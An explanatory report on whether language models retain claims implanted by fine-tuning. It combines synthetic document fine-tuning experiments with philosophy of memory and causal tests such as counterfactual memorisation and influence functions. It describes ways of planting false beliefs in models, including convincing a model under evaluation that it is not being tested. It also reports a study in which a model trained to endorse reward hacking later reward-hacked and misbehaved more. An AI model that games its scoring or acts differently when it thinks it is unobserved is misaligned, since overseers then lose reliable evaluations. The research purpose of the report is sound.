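# How to tell whether a language model retains knowledge inserted by fine-tuning

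## What it means to insert knowledge by fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers the program multiplies by are the model's weights. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of weights. Their values allow the model to answer questions about Paris or gravity without a document to read from.

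Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training they start from random values and run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. After each batch of text an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The quantity that the algorithm lowers is the loss,

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of those before it. Nobody writes a fact into the model at any point. It comes to continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because so many pages make that the continuation with the lowest loss. The training text ends at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and later events leave no mark.

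Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant, and they can also use it to teach the assistant a new claim, which it will then often repeat. This repetition does not by itself show whether the model knows the claim, believes it, or has only learned to say it.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so experimenters commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction that is added to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the correction is the product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and a rank of 64, training adjusts about one million numbers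 instead of 67 million.

### Three routes for a claim

An implanted claim is a statement, true or false, that developers have deliberately prompted, edited or trained a model to treat as true. Prompting takes the least effort. Developers put the claim in text before the conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the claim disappears when the prompt is removed. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this contextual memory and distinguishes it from parametric memory, which is stored in the weights.

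Direct editing changes the weights without any training text. Methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat a layer of the network as a table of keys and values, in which the internal representation of a subject ("France") is the key that retrieves an object ("Paris"). To change the capital to Rome, the method finds a layer that holds the old association, records the network's activity for "France" and for "Rome", and solves for a small change to that layer's matrix that maps the "France" activity to the "Rome" activity. These methods suit few claims beyond those with one subject and one object. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared all three routes in *Believe It or Not* and had to split their claims into single sentences for direct editing. A short sentence about an amendment that passed by 52 to 48 per cent does not identify the amendment, but adding enough context to identify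 it makes the representation that the method uses for the subject less distinct.

The remaining route is to train the model on text that states the claim or takes it for granted.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The best-studied form of this training is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which further trains a model on many machine-written documents (articles, textbook pages, reports) that all treat the implanted claim as true. Slocum and colleagues adapted their version from an earlier method by Rowan Wang and others.

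Researchers begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios, the description includes a discoverer, an Oxford analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans and a Swiss hedge fund that profits from the effect. The claim alone would leave too many questions open, such as whether a year on Earth would still have its present length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. The description can settle such questions in advance so that the documents do not contradict one another.

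A second language model writes the documents. It lists types of document, proposes specific documents of each type, drafts them, then critiques and revises the drafts. One round of revision strengthened the implanted claim, but a second had no effect or weakened it slightly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a similar pipeline and also varies the register, length and stance, so that some documents state the claim outright and others mention it in passing. Slocum and colleagues generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim, which comes to about 20 million tokens and costs roughly $80.

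Two measures make the trained model less likely to bring up the claim where it isn't relevant, though they don't eliminate the problem. The experimenters put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and mask it, excluding its tokens from the loss, so that the model learns to write such documents after the tag but not to produce the tag itself. They also mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 documents of ordinary web text. Without these measures, a model that had learned a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio could mention the drug when asked a general question about how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases.

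The main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in late 2024 and that is now far behind the strongest systems. Slocum and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each of 24 claims, using adapters of rank 64. The model typically begins to answer in line with the implanted claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The change to the weights can be tiny, since adapters of rank 1 also worked, provided that the training ran over the documents ten times.

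All 24 claims are false, and they fall into four plausibility classes according to how much the model's earlier training speaks against them.

| Class | What stands against the claim | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |
| Subtle | Specialist knowledge; the claim sounds right until someone inspects it | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | 5 |
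| Before-cutoff event | Reports of the real event in the training text | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | 5 |
| After-cutoff event | Nothing, since the training text ends earlier | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | 5 |

The sorting is by rule of thumb, and a measurement works better. Before any fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues gave the model a choice between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most of their tests, that probability accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation in how well the implanting later worked. When they asked the model directly how plausible each claim was, its answers predicted much less.

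### What a right answer leaves open

Suppose developers use SDF to train a model on the claim "Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge", with thousands of obituaries, engineering lectures and tourist guides. Neither the engineer nor the bridge exists. A user then asks who designed the Varnholt Bridge, and the model answers "Mira Osk". At least four things besides a lasting effect of the right kind could have produced this answer.

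1. The model already held the claim. If Osk were a real and famous engineer, pre-training would have supplied her name and the fine-tuning nothing. With after-cutoff events this is a practical problem, because the untrained Llama model already sided with many of the false versions. Slocum and colleagues explain why: they had picked surprising real events, and the false version, in which the event never happened, was the one to expect.

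2. The model guessed. On a question with two options a coin toss scores 50 per cent, and the wording may narrow the field further. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, met a relative of this problem in passages that a model gave back word for word although they seemed to be very rare in its training data. Just over half were templates whose variable parts the prompt had usually supplied, and another 17 per cent followed a pattern such as a number series. Some of the passages were within reach of a copy of the model saved before it had met them.

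3. The model read the claim in its prompt. Ordinary chat models tend to reveal this. When Sutradhar and Roger put false claims into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, it went along with them in 30 per cent of its answers, but in only 8 per cent did it do so without naming the prompt as its source. Silence about the source proves little, however. The same researchers went on to reward a model for not mentioning the prompt, the mentions became rarer, and they concede that this may have changed how the model talks without changing how far it believes.

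4. The model completed a memorised string. If the sentence "The designer of the Varnholt Bridge was Mira Osk" stood in thousands of documents, its opening may call up the name and nothing more, and the model may be at a loss when a user asks what else Osk built. Repetition is what makes this possible. Huang and colleagues showed a model with 6.9 billion weights a passage once, in a batch of 128, and it could afterwards give back about 12 tokens of it at best. SDF repeats its claim thousands of times, though in changing words. Varied wording matters here, and a direct question will not reveal its absence: Slocum and colleagues found that mere paraphrases of one text did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, and fell behind where the model had to use the claim.

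### Five verbs

A model reproduces a claim when it repeats the claim in response to a question that resembles the training text, without showing that it can do anything more with it. The answer "Mira Osk" is a reproduction in all four cases above. The extreme form is verbatim memorisation, in which the model outputs long sequences that exactly match training text. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from recalling facts.

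A model retains a claim if training has left a lasting state in it that encodes the claim and that it can use in new situations. For example, such a model would mention Osk at the bridge when asked for a walking tour of Varnholt. Zhang and colleagues similarly define memory as a persistent state that the model can later read and that affects its output, but they include states stored in a prompt or an outside database. This report excludes both because a model can read a claim from either source without having retained it.

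Belief is harder to define. Sutradhar and Roger stipulate that a model believes a claim if it behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like one from ordinary pre-training. They judge it by whether the model uses the claim in reasoning, how firmly it holds the claim under challenge, and how it represents the claim internally. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* makes the more sceptical point that models have no crisp beliefs to check, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. If that is right, "does the model believe that Osk designed the bridge?" may have no yes-or-no answer, and it would be more honest to report which tendencies are present. A belief can be false on any of these accounts, so false claims are well suited to testing for belief.

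To remember a claim, a model must hold it now because it encountered it earlier, through a stored state called a memory trace. Philosophers disagree about what that link has to be like. A model that worked out the designer from other evidence could believe the right thing without remembering it.

Knowing a claim requires that the claim be true and, on most views, that the belief depend on the facts and not only on the training text. Suppose the bridge were real and Osk had designed it. If the developers had put a different name in the documents, the model would probably hold that name just as firmly. This is a reason to doubt that the model knows who designed the bridge, although a schoolchild with a single textbook is not obviously better placed. Much of the technical literature uses the word more loosely, classing SDF as "knowledge editing" even where every claim is false. Zhang and colleagues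 count as knowledge any fact that a model can stably reproduce and that someone can verify, so reliably reciting a true sentence would meet their standard. Experiments with false claims can show that a model retains and believes a claim, but not that it knows it.

### Why recitation is not enough

Which of these states a developer needs depends on how the model will be used. Zhang and colleagues open with a doctor whose AI assistant recommends a drug that went out of use three years earlier. Suppose the developers then train the assistant on this change. If the assistant can now state that the drug is obsolete but still includes the drug in a treatment plan, the update has failed.

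Safety researchers need something closer to belief. Sutradhar and Roger describe attempts to convince a model under evaluation that it is not being tested, and the building of "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate flaw so that others can practise detecting it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists further uses, including giving a model background knowledge about its own training and instilling values through synthetic documents. The method is also used outside research. Anthropic names SDF, on documents consistent with its written constitution for Claude, as one of three steps in aligning the model.

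If fine-tuning inserts a claim only superficially, it could fail to serve its purpose without anyone noticing. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored) as acceptable behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied the view in related tasks and held to it in debate more than the original model did. The researchers had hoped that this belief would keep later training in reward hacking from making the model misbehave more widely, but after that training it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents.

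## Remembering as a causal link to the past

Under the definition above, a state in the model counts as retention only if the training produced it, and an answer draws on the implanted claim only if that state helps cause the answer. Philosophers have argued for sixty years about whether human remembering requires this kind of causal link, and the requirement has proved harder to state than it looks.

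The debate goes back to "Remembering", a 1966 paper in which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher tried to define what it is to remember. Causal accounts were out of favour among philosophers of mind at the time. Norman Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein, had written in 1963 that the way we talk about memory implies nothing about what causes our memories. Others held that remembering something is just having known it ever since first learning it. Martin and Deutscher thought that such accounts lost the distinction everyone relies on between remembering an event and remembering what somebody said about it.

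### Three conditions

Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the conditions with which Martin and Deutscher began. A person remembers a public event, such as a car accident, only if:

1. he now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy;
2. he observed the event;
3. his experience of the event was operative in producing a state (or a series of states) in him that was finally operative in producing the representation.

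A painting can represent an event, just as a sentence or a mental image can. A cause is called "operative" if it actually produces a result, even if something else would have produced the same result at the same time. For example, when a man describes a crash he saw, seeing it is the operative cause of his description, even if he would otherwise have read about it in the paper.

In Martin and Deutscher's best-known case, someone asks a painter for an imaginary landscape. His parents recognise the painting as the view from a house where the family lived when he was a child. He doesn't recall the house and thinks he made the scene up. Martin and Deutscher hold that he is remembering, because the only reasonable explanation for the likeness is that he once saw the view. If they are right, a person can remember something without believing that it ever existed.

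Dorothea Debus disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), she holds that a person must be disposed to take a genuine memory into account when he forms judgements about the past, and the painter takes no account of his. The same problem could easily arise with a language model trained on documents about Mira Osk. The model might give her name to the engineer in a short story set in Varnholt, and then deny that she existed when a user asks. By Martin and Deutscher's standard, the story could draw on a memory of the documents, even though the model shows no sign of believing them.

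### The right kind of link

The three conditions exclude representations that match the past only by coincidence. Suppose a man completely forgets an accident, and someone who knows nothing about it happens to implant in him a "memory" that matches it in every detail. His experience of the accident played no part in producing this "memory", so he does not remember the accident.

The case of Kent is harder. Kent tells his friend Gray what he saw of an accident. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him the details. Kent later forgets that anyone told him and believes he remembers the first accident. He meets all three conditions. His account is accurate, he was there, and his experience helped produce the account, since without it he would have had nothing to tell Gray. Yet Martin and Deutscher think Kent clearly does not remember the accident. Philosophers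 now call such cases relearning.

According to Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Martin and Deutscher's remedy is to require that the experience itself produce the state a person draws on when prompted to remember. Kent doesn't meet this requirement, because the state the accident left in him is gone and he answers from one that Gray's words produced.

A simpler rule would be that the causal chain must stay inside the person's body. Martin and Deutscher gave a counterexample in each direction. In the first, a student who cannot remember some chemical formulae burns them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the examination. The chain never leaves his body, but he does not remember what he read in the chemistry book. The marks prompt him completely, so he can give back no more than they supply. In the second, imaginary creatures receive a metal box at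 birth and can remember nothing when they are away from it. While connected to the box, they simply remember, as people do, without putting questions to it, although part of the chain runs outside their bodies. So the location of the stored state matters little compared with whether the creature remembers by means of it or reads the answer off it.

In another case, an accident leaves a man so suggestible that he believes whatever anyone tells him about his past, and someone then tells him about the accident. His suggestibility came from the accident, has lasted, and affects what he now says, but it carries no information about the accident. Martin and Deutscher therefore also required the stored state to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. Most philosophers now think this goes too far into matters that only brain research can settle, and they require a "memory trace" instead,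 which is a more neutral term.

Sven Bernecker has defended the causal theory at the greatest length. Álvarez, in *Remembering and relearning*, states the condition that Bernecker shares with Martin and Deutscher, which is that a person remembers a past event only if a memory trace that originated in his experience of the event causally connects that experience to his present representation. Bernecker says the basic problem for any such theory is to rule out relearning. He also holds that a memory may lose detail but may not gain any. He distinguishes a memory's truth, which is its fit with the event, from its authenticity, which is its fit with the person's experience of the event. A witness who mistook a blue car for a green one and later reports a green car has an authentic memory that is not true.

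### Is the trace needed?

Malcolm returned to the subject in 1977 with a narrower objection. He argued that we can accept that experiences cause memories without supposing that anything persists in between. If someone says that a boat capsized last week and we ask how he knows, he might answer that he saw it happen. He is making a causal claim, but he isn't describing any process that went on inside him all week. Malcolm thought that philosophers infer persisting traces, which no surgeon has observed, only because they dislike the idea of a cause that acts across a gap in time.

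De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, accepts that the case for traces is an inference to the best explanation, and reads the painter case in the same way. He replies to Malcolm that direct causation across time, even if possible, is a poor explanation because it leaves many causal questions about remembering unanswered. Kent's story raises one of these questions, which is why a blow to the head between the first accident and his later account of it should make any difference if nothing persisted in him during that time.

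This dispute hardly matters for language models. The weights are stored in a file, so we can confirm that something persisted by comparing the file before and after training. In a new conversation with an empty prompt, training can affect the answer only through those weights. We still have to find out whether the change encodes the implanted claim or only something that produces the same answer.

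### Remembering without a link

Kourken Michaelian rejects the causal condition altogether. His simulation theory starts from evidence that people use much the same brain systems to imagine future events as to remember past ones. Imagining next week's dinner cannot draw on a trace of that dinner, so the system can evidently work without traces of the events it represents. Experiments also show that memory adds content, since people who have seen part of a scene often remember parts that were outside their view. If some of a memory's content can come from elsewhere, Michaelian sees no principled reason why all of it can't. On his account, remembering is imagining an event from one's own past with a properly functioning system that aims to represent that past. "Properly functioning" means roughly that the system tends to get things right.

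Langland-Hassan objects that the theory counts too much as remembering. His example is a man who reads in his exercise log that he went running 459 days ago, and who has owned the same shoes for two years. If the man now pictures himself tying those shoes that morning, he will picture it accurately, so the theory would say he remembers it.

Kent, too, may turn out to remember his accident. Michaelian at first excluded such cases by requiring that the person contribute some of the content himself, but he later dropped this condition because only intuition supported it. Álvarez challenges everyone who holds that relearning is never remembering. Many people have a memory from about the age of three that they may have forgotten and then regained from their parents' retelling. If Michaelian is right that remembering can make use of testimony, nothing in his theory excludes these cases, and Álvarez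 argues that the same is true of two recent versions of the causal theory. Their defenders could add a clause against relearning, but they would have only intuition to justify it. That intuition may not be widely shared. *Experimental philosophy of memory* (2021) mentions preliminary data in which people judged relearning to be neither clearly genuine memory nor clearly just apparent memory.

Álvarez may well be right about the verb "to remember", but the question about fine-tuning remains either way. On Martin and Deutscher's account, Kent does retain something, because he still remembers what Gray told him, but he doesn't owe it to the accident. A developer who asks whether a particular round of training put a claim into a model is likewise asking what the model's answer is due to, and she can't find out using a theory that drops the causal condition.

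### When many experiences shape one trace

Another objection comes from supporters of the causal theory. The condition that Álvarez ascribes to Bernecker assumes that a trace originates in one experience. On the distributed view of memory, which was inspired by artificial neural networks, an experience adjusts the strength of many connections that countless other experiences have also adjusted, so it leaves no separate record. Sarah Robins concluded that such blended traces have no distinguishable histories. Nothing in the network then identifies which event the person remembers, or distinguishes remembering from relearning.

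Langland-Hassan calls a trace monogamous if it serves a single event and promiscuous if it blends several. He accepts the objection and adds an example from his own cooking. He made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months and cannot remember the first time, although he can picture it just as accurately. This would be puzzling if the brain stored a separate recording of each event, because it would gain nothing from keeping a dozen recordings it could not tell apart. He instead compares traces to stage props, which a theatre reuses in every scene set in a kitchen.

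He replies to Robins that the link to a single event can run through something other than the trace. Cooking the saag paneer left him with a lasting belief that he had cooked it exactly once, and this belief, together with the props, now helps to produce the mental picture. Repetition destroys the belief but leaves the props intact, which is why he can no longer remember the first oatmeal. For very recent events, a short-lived ease of processing could also provide the link. A man at the lift who is unsure whether he has locked his door finds it unusually easy to picture himself locking it, because he did so a minute ago.

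Langland-Hassan offers these only as possibilities, and Álvarez objects that the belief is distinct from the trace, so a man in Kent's position could lose the trace and keep the belief, and the proposal would no longer rule him out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, which is that although storage blends everything, the pattern of activity at the moment of recall is a distinct representation of one event. That may settle what the person is representing, but it doesn't settle where the content came from, which was the difficulty.

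### The document and the bridge

Suppose that the Varnholt Bridge is real and that Mira Osk designed it, so that there is an event to remember. A model taught this through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) answers "Mira Osk". It fails the second condition because it never observed her designing anything and only processed texts about her. Better documents would not change this. The model is in the same position as Kent after Gray told him about the accident, except that Kent had been in the accident.

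Markus Werning's theory might avoid this problem. He holds that a listener who follows a vivid report simulates seeing and doing the things described, and that this vicarious experience of the event can leave a trace. Álvarez uses the theory in his third argument, because Kent could have such an experience while Gray was talking. Michaelian objects that Kent experiences a report in the conversation, not the accident. The objection looks sound, and it is stronger for a language model. Werning relies on evidence that people understand language partly by using the brain systems for perception and movement, and a model trained only on text has no such systems.

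But an implanted claim is seldom meant to be a memory of an event. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, roughly memory for events in one's own life, from semantic memory, which concerns the world in general, such as remembering that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. A memory about one's own past can also be semantic, so the subject matter does not determine which kind it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who visited the CN Tower as a child but remembers that fact only because his parents told him later.

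Martin and Deutscher's three conditions are for remembering events. Remembering a fact, such as that Budapest is a capital, does not require having observed it. But a causal condition remains. The person must have learned the claim, and a state produced by that learning must now help produce the answer. Even the view that remembering is continued knowing seems to require this, and Deutscher argued in 1989 that no plausible account of retaining knowledge leaves out the causal connection. If remembering is continued knowing, however, one cannot remember a falsehood, because one cannot know it. This is a good reason to say that a model trained on a false claim "retains" it, and to keep the word "remembers" for less contested cases.

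The model might also remember processing a particular document, as a person remembers reading an obituary over breakfast. SDF gives little reason to expect this. Its loss rewards predicting the obituary's words, which doesn't require the model to represent having processed them. Similarly, Kent remembers what Gray said but has forgotten their conversation.

### Does encoding need perception?

It may seem odd to call it learning when engineers adjust the numbers in a file, but Najenson (2023) discusses a stranger biological case in *Encoding without perceiving*. Researchers have used optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on or off with light, to create memory traces in animals without any sensory perception of what the traces concern. Najenson calls this optogenetic memory implantation, compares it with normal encoding, and asks how we should rethink the causal chain that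 leads to remembering.

Under Martin and Deutscher's second condition, the animal does not remember an event, because it observed none. But it has a trace, and if this later guides its behaviour, the trace functions like one acquired through the senses. Perceiving something and having a trace are therefore separate requirements, and a model could have a trace without having perceived anything. People may ordinarily use "remember" more liberally than philosophers do. *Experimental philosophy of memory* reports a study by Dranseika in which people were willing to speak of remembering even when the memory was artificially implanted and the event never happened.

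Direct editing resembles optogenetic implantation because the experimenter writes the new association straight into the network. SDF is closer to reading, since the weights change only as the model processes text. Retention does not depend on whether either process counts as experience.

### Fine-tuning and the causal conditions

The remaining conditions apply surprisingly well to language models, and each of the odd cases has a counterpart that a developer could encounter.

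A model that finds Osk's name in its prompt is like the student with the burned palm, reading the answer off something in front of it. So is a model that searches a database during a conversation. The metal boxes correspond to the low-rank adapters described earlier. An adapter can sit in a separate file, and without it the model may be unable to say anything about Osk. But when developers load the adapter, the model computes with its numbers as it does with its other weights, rather than looking up the claim. By Martin and Deutscher's reasoning, a claim held in an adapter can therefore count as the model's own memory, even though someone can remove the adapter in a second.

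The case of the suggestible man raises a harder problem. Training on thousands of documents about an invented engineer might make a model more ready to accept whatever a question assumes. A user asks, "When did Mira Osk finish the Varnholt Bridge?", and the model supplies a year. Training produced a lasting state that helps cause this answer, but that state may contain nothing about Osk. The user could check by asking who designed the bridge without naming anyone, or by asking about a second invented engineer who appeared in no document. If the model answers as readily about the second engineer as about Osk, it has become more ready to accept what questions assume, and its answer about Osk is no evidence that it retained the inserted knowledge.

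A model can relearn a claim from its own answers posted on the web. Suppose a model learns a claim about Osk in training and users post its answers online. Later training erases the claim, and a further round then includes those posts. The first training is a cause of what the model says today, but only through the posts, which correspond to Gray. The model does retain the claim, but because of the last round of training, unless something from the first round survived the erasure. Unusually fast relearning would suggest that it did.

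If a model already gave the implanted answer before training, as Llama did for many after-cutoff events, an unchanged answer afterwards doesn't show whether the training left anything behind. The training may have left nothing, or it may have produced a new state that now causes the answer. Martin and Deutscher's notion of an operative cause allows for the second possibility. For example, seeing the crash can cause a person's description of it, even if the newspaper would have supplied the same description anyway.

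A model that has learned the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law cannot have a true memory in Bernecker's sense, because the claim is false. It can have something like an authentic memory, because its answer fits what the documents stated. *Experimental philosophy of memory* describes unpublished data in which people were more willing to count false but authentic images as memories than true but inauthentic ones, which suggests that ordinary judgement gives authenticity more weight than truth.

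Bernecker's ban on added content fits language models less well. Researchers who implant a claim want the model to draw consequences that no document stated. By a strict standard of preservation, a model that recites one memorised sentence about Osk remembers better than a model that works out which other bridges she might have influenced. The recited sentence also passes the causal test, because training stored it and it now produces the answer. So although any account of retention needs a causal link of the right kind, that link is not enough to distinguish retention from merely completing a string.

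### Blended weights

Robins's objection concerns networks in which every experience adjusts the same connections, such as language models. There may be no answer to which page taught a model that Paris is the capital of France, because the pages' contributions may be impossible to separate.

The SDF documents blend together just as thoroughly. Forty thousand texts assert the same claim in different words, so, as in the oatmeal case but on a large scale, repetition strengthens the claim until no single text remains distinct. Langland-Hassan's solution does not help here. It would require something like a belief by the model that it had encountered this obituary exactly once, or an impression of it that is still fresh, and the procedure supplies neither.

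This matters less for facts, since most people remember the capital of Hungary without knowing which lesson taught it to them. A developer needs to know whether the claim came from her documents or from earlier training, and this can be easier to determine in a model than in a brain. With a separate adapter for each claim, as Slocum and colleagues had, she knows exactly which texts produced the change. If she removes the adapter, whatever the model still says about Osk comes from earlier training. She loses this advantage if she trains on several claims at once or adds the documents to pre-training.

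Using a separate adapter only partly isolates the cause of an answer. The adapter works only with the original weights, which supply what the model has learned about engineers, bridges and obituaries. Besides their claim, the training documents had a style, a cast of institutions and a confident tone, any of which might have moved the model towards the answer. If removing the adapter changes the answer, the training mattered. To learn whether naming Osk in the documents mattered, experimenters have to repeat the training with a different name.

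## Showing that the training caused the answer

A developer can test whether training caused a language model's answer by copying the file of weights, training the copies on different texts, and asking each copy who designed the Varnholt Bridge. Nobody can run a similar test on Kent, because his life can't be rerun without the accident. If the copies answer differently, the difference comes from their training or from chance. The more closely their training matched in other respects, the stronger the evidence that the texts caused the difference.

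### The score before training

The easiest comparison requires only one training run. The experimenter asks the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and subtracts the first score from the second. Suppose a model gives the implanted answer to 80 of 100 questions before fine-tuning and to 90 afterwards. Then at most 10 points are due to the fine-tuning, and even those may be due to chance, because the difference between two such samples has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 5 points.

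Multiple-choice questions need a correction, because a model that has learned nothing still gets some of them right. If a model has learned the answer to a share p of the questions and picks evenly among k options on the rest, its expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives

p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A score of 70 per cent on four-option questions thus corresponds to having learned 60 per cent of the answers. With two options, scores of 80 and 90 per cent correspond to having learned 60 and 80 per cent. The corrected gain is 20 points, although the score rose by only 10, because the formula assumes that half of the earlier guesses were right by luck.

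However, models rarely guess evenly among the k options, especially when a claim is plausible, so the untrained model's score is a better estimate of its guessing than 1/k. If the untrained model scores 80 per cent and the trained model scores 90 per cent, the corrected score is (90 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 50 per cent. This means that training achieved half of the improvement that was still possible.

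The after-cutoff events in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues are real examples of claims that the model found likely before fine-tuning. On open-ended questions about these events, the model declined to answer half of the time before fine-tuning, giving its knowledge cutoff as the reason, but only 20 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers scored each model only on the questions it answered, so the two scores cover different sets of questions.

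Suppose that the untrained model answers 50 of 100 questions and gives the implanted answer to 40 of them, while the trained model answers 80 and gives the implanted answer to 72. The refusal rates are real, but the other figures are invented. As shares of the questions answered, the scores are again 80 and 90 per cent, but the number of implanted answers has risen by 32. If training had only made the model more willing to answer, and it still gave the implanted answer 80 per cent of the time, it would have given 64 implanted answers. Greater willingness could therefore explain 24 of the 32 extra answers. The ceiling of 10 points holds only for a score that counts refusals.

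Removing the adapter adds nothing to a comparison with the baseline score, because taking away the correction BA just restores the untrained model. Removal does add something when a model carries several separately trained adapters and the experimenter takes out only the one for Osk.

Scaling the adapter down gives a little more information. The experimenter replaces W + BA with W + αBA and watches how the answer fades as α moves from 1 towards 0. If it fades steadily, that ties the answer to the size of the weight change. It doesn't show what the model would have learned from fewer documents, because no training run produced the scaled-down models.

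### Names that nobody could guess

An event after the cutoff is new to the model but may still be predictable, while an invented name can be both new and arbitrary. If no text before the fine-tuning mentions Mira Osk or the Varnholt Bridge, the model can't have learned the connection between them earlier, and a baseline near zero confirms that the model can't guess it either.

It takes some work to check that test passages are new to a model. Huang and colleagues took 100 passages from web pages published after their model's training data cutoff, then verified that none shared 50 or more consecutive characters with that data. They also made a second set by shuffling the tokens of each passage, so that knowledge of ordinary language would be almost no help in predicting them. The models memorised the shuffled passages less well in nearly every comparison. General skill with language evidently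 helps a model store a text as well as guess it, so a low score on arbitrary material may underestimate how well the model would retain a more natural claim.

Invented names need similar care. If a language model proposed the name "Mira Osk", other models may favour it too, so drawing the name at random from a long list would be safer. Even a perfectly chosen name rules out only earlier knowledge and lucky guesses, and doesn't show which feature of the fine-tuning produced the answer.

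### Training again without the documents

A fine-tuned model has had more training than the model it started from. To separate the effect of specific texts from the effect of further training in general, experimenters need a control model that receives the same amount of training without those texts.

Huang and colleagues built such controls from Pythia, a family of openly published models. They continued pre-training from one saved checkpoint in two separate runs over the same stretch of data. In the treatment run, they replaced some of the data, at regular intervals, with their test passages. In some experiments they also reconstructed the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights and keeps a running record of its recent adjustments. Starting with a blank record would have given the first few batches too much effect.

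In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pre-trained eight main models in pairs, with one or eight billion weights each. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary English text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. Comparing the pairs shows, for example, that these models are more likely to memorise a passage the more often it occurs relative to the size of the whole training set.

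*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives the general definition. For a text x, a training procedure A and a measure M of how well a model does on x,

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)],

where S is a random subset of the training texts that contains x, and S′ is one that doesn't. E stands for the average over many subsets and training runs. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the formula and explains that only a large difference counts as memorisation, because it ties the good performance to exposure in training. A sentence that any competent model could complete scores near zero, however perfectly a model recites it.

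Computing the averages requires training many models. The experiments behind the definition used 400, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). Researchers can reuse the same models for every text by grouping them by whether their training data included it. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained in the same way on complementary halves of the data, gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. But the estimate is noisy because it depends on chance variation in one split and two training runs.

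With SDF, removing one document, such as an obituary, would reveal almost nothing, because 39,999 others would still name Osk and the answer would stay the same. The experimenter has to remove every document that names the designer and retrain the model, since there is no reliable way to subtract the documents afterwards. Wei and colleagues tried several unlearning methods, which are further rounds of training meant to erase particular texts. Each method either failed to bring a model to the level of its partner, which was never trained on the texts, or damaged what the model was supposed to keep.

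### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, which statisticians developed decades ago, estimate what retraining would show. Suppose a model has trained on N documents, and let f be the log-probability it gives to the answer "Osk". Then having included a document z changed f by approximately

−(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in weight space that raises the loss on z fastest, ∇f is the direction that raises f fastest, and H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. The estimate is positive if, after adjusting for curvature, a change that makes z more probable also makes "Osk" more probable.

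The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing z would change the weights only slightly. A single pass over 40,000 documents may not reach a minimum. H is also far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so practical methods approximate it.

Retraining is the proper way to check such estimates. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that attribute answers to training data, does this with corrupted facts. Some of its training examples replace Italy with Canada, and a model trained on them completes "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" with "Canada". The benchmark ranks the training examples by their estimated effect, removes the top ten for each entity and retrains. The model then gives the false answer less often, and the drop is larger when attribution methods choose the examples than when simpler baselines do.

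This is good evidence that the estimates can find the examples that matter when there are few of them. SDF is a harder case, because each of the 40,000 documents has little effect on its own, though their combined effect is decisive. The sum of the separate estimates may not equal that combined effect. Influence functions are therefore better for finding documents that may have contributed to the answer than for establishing that the training caused it.

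### Twin models

Removing all the documents removes more than the claim, because the model also no longer learns that the Varnholt Bridge exists or that confident answers about it are appropriate. Twin models avoid this problem because they are two copies of one model, trained on texts that differ only in the implanted claim.

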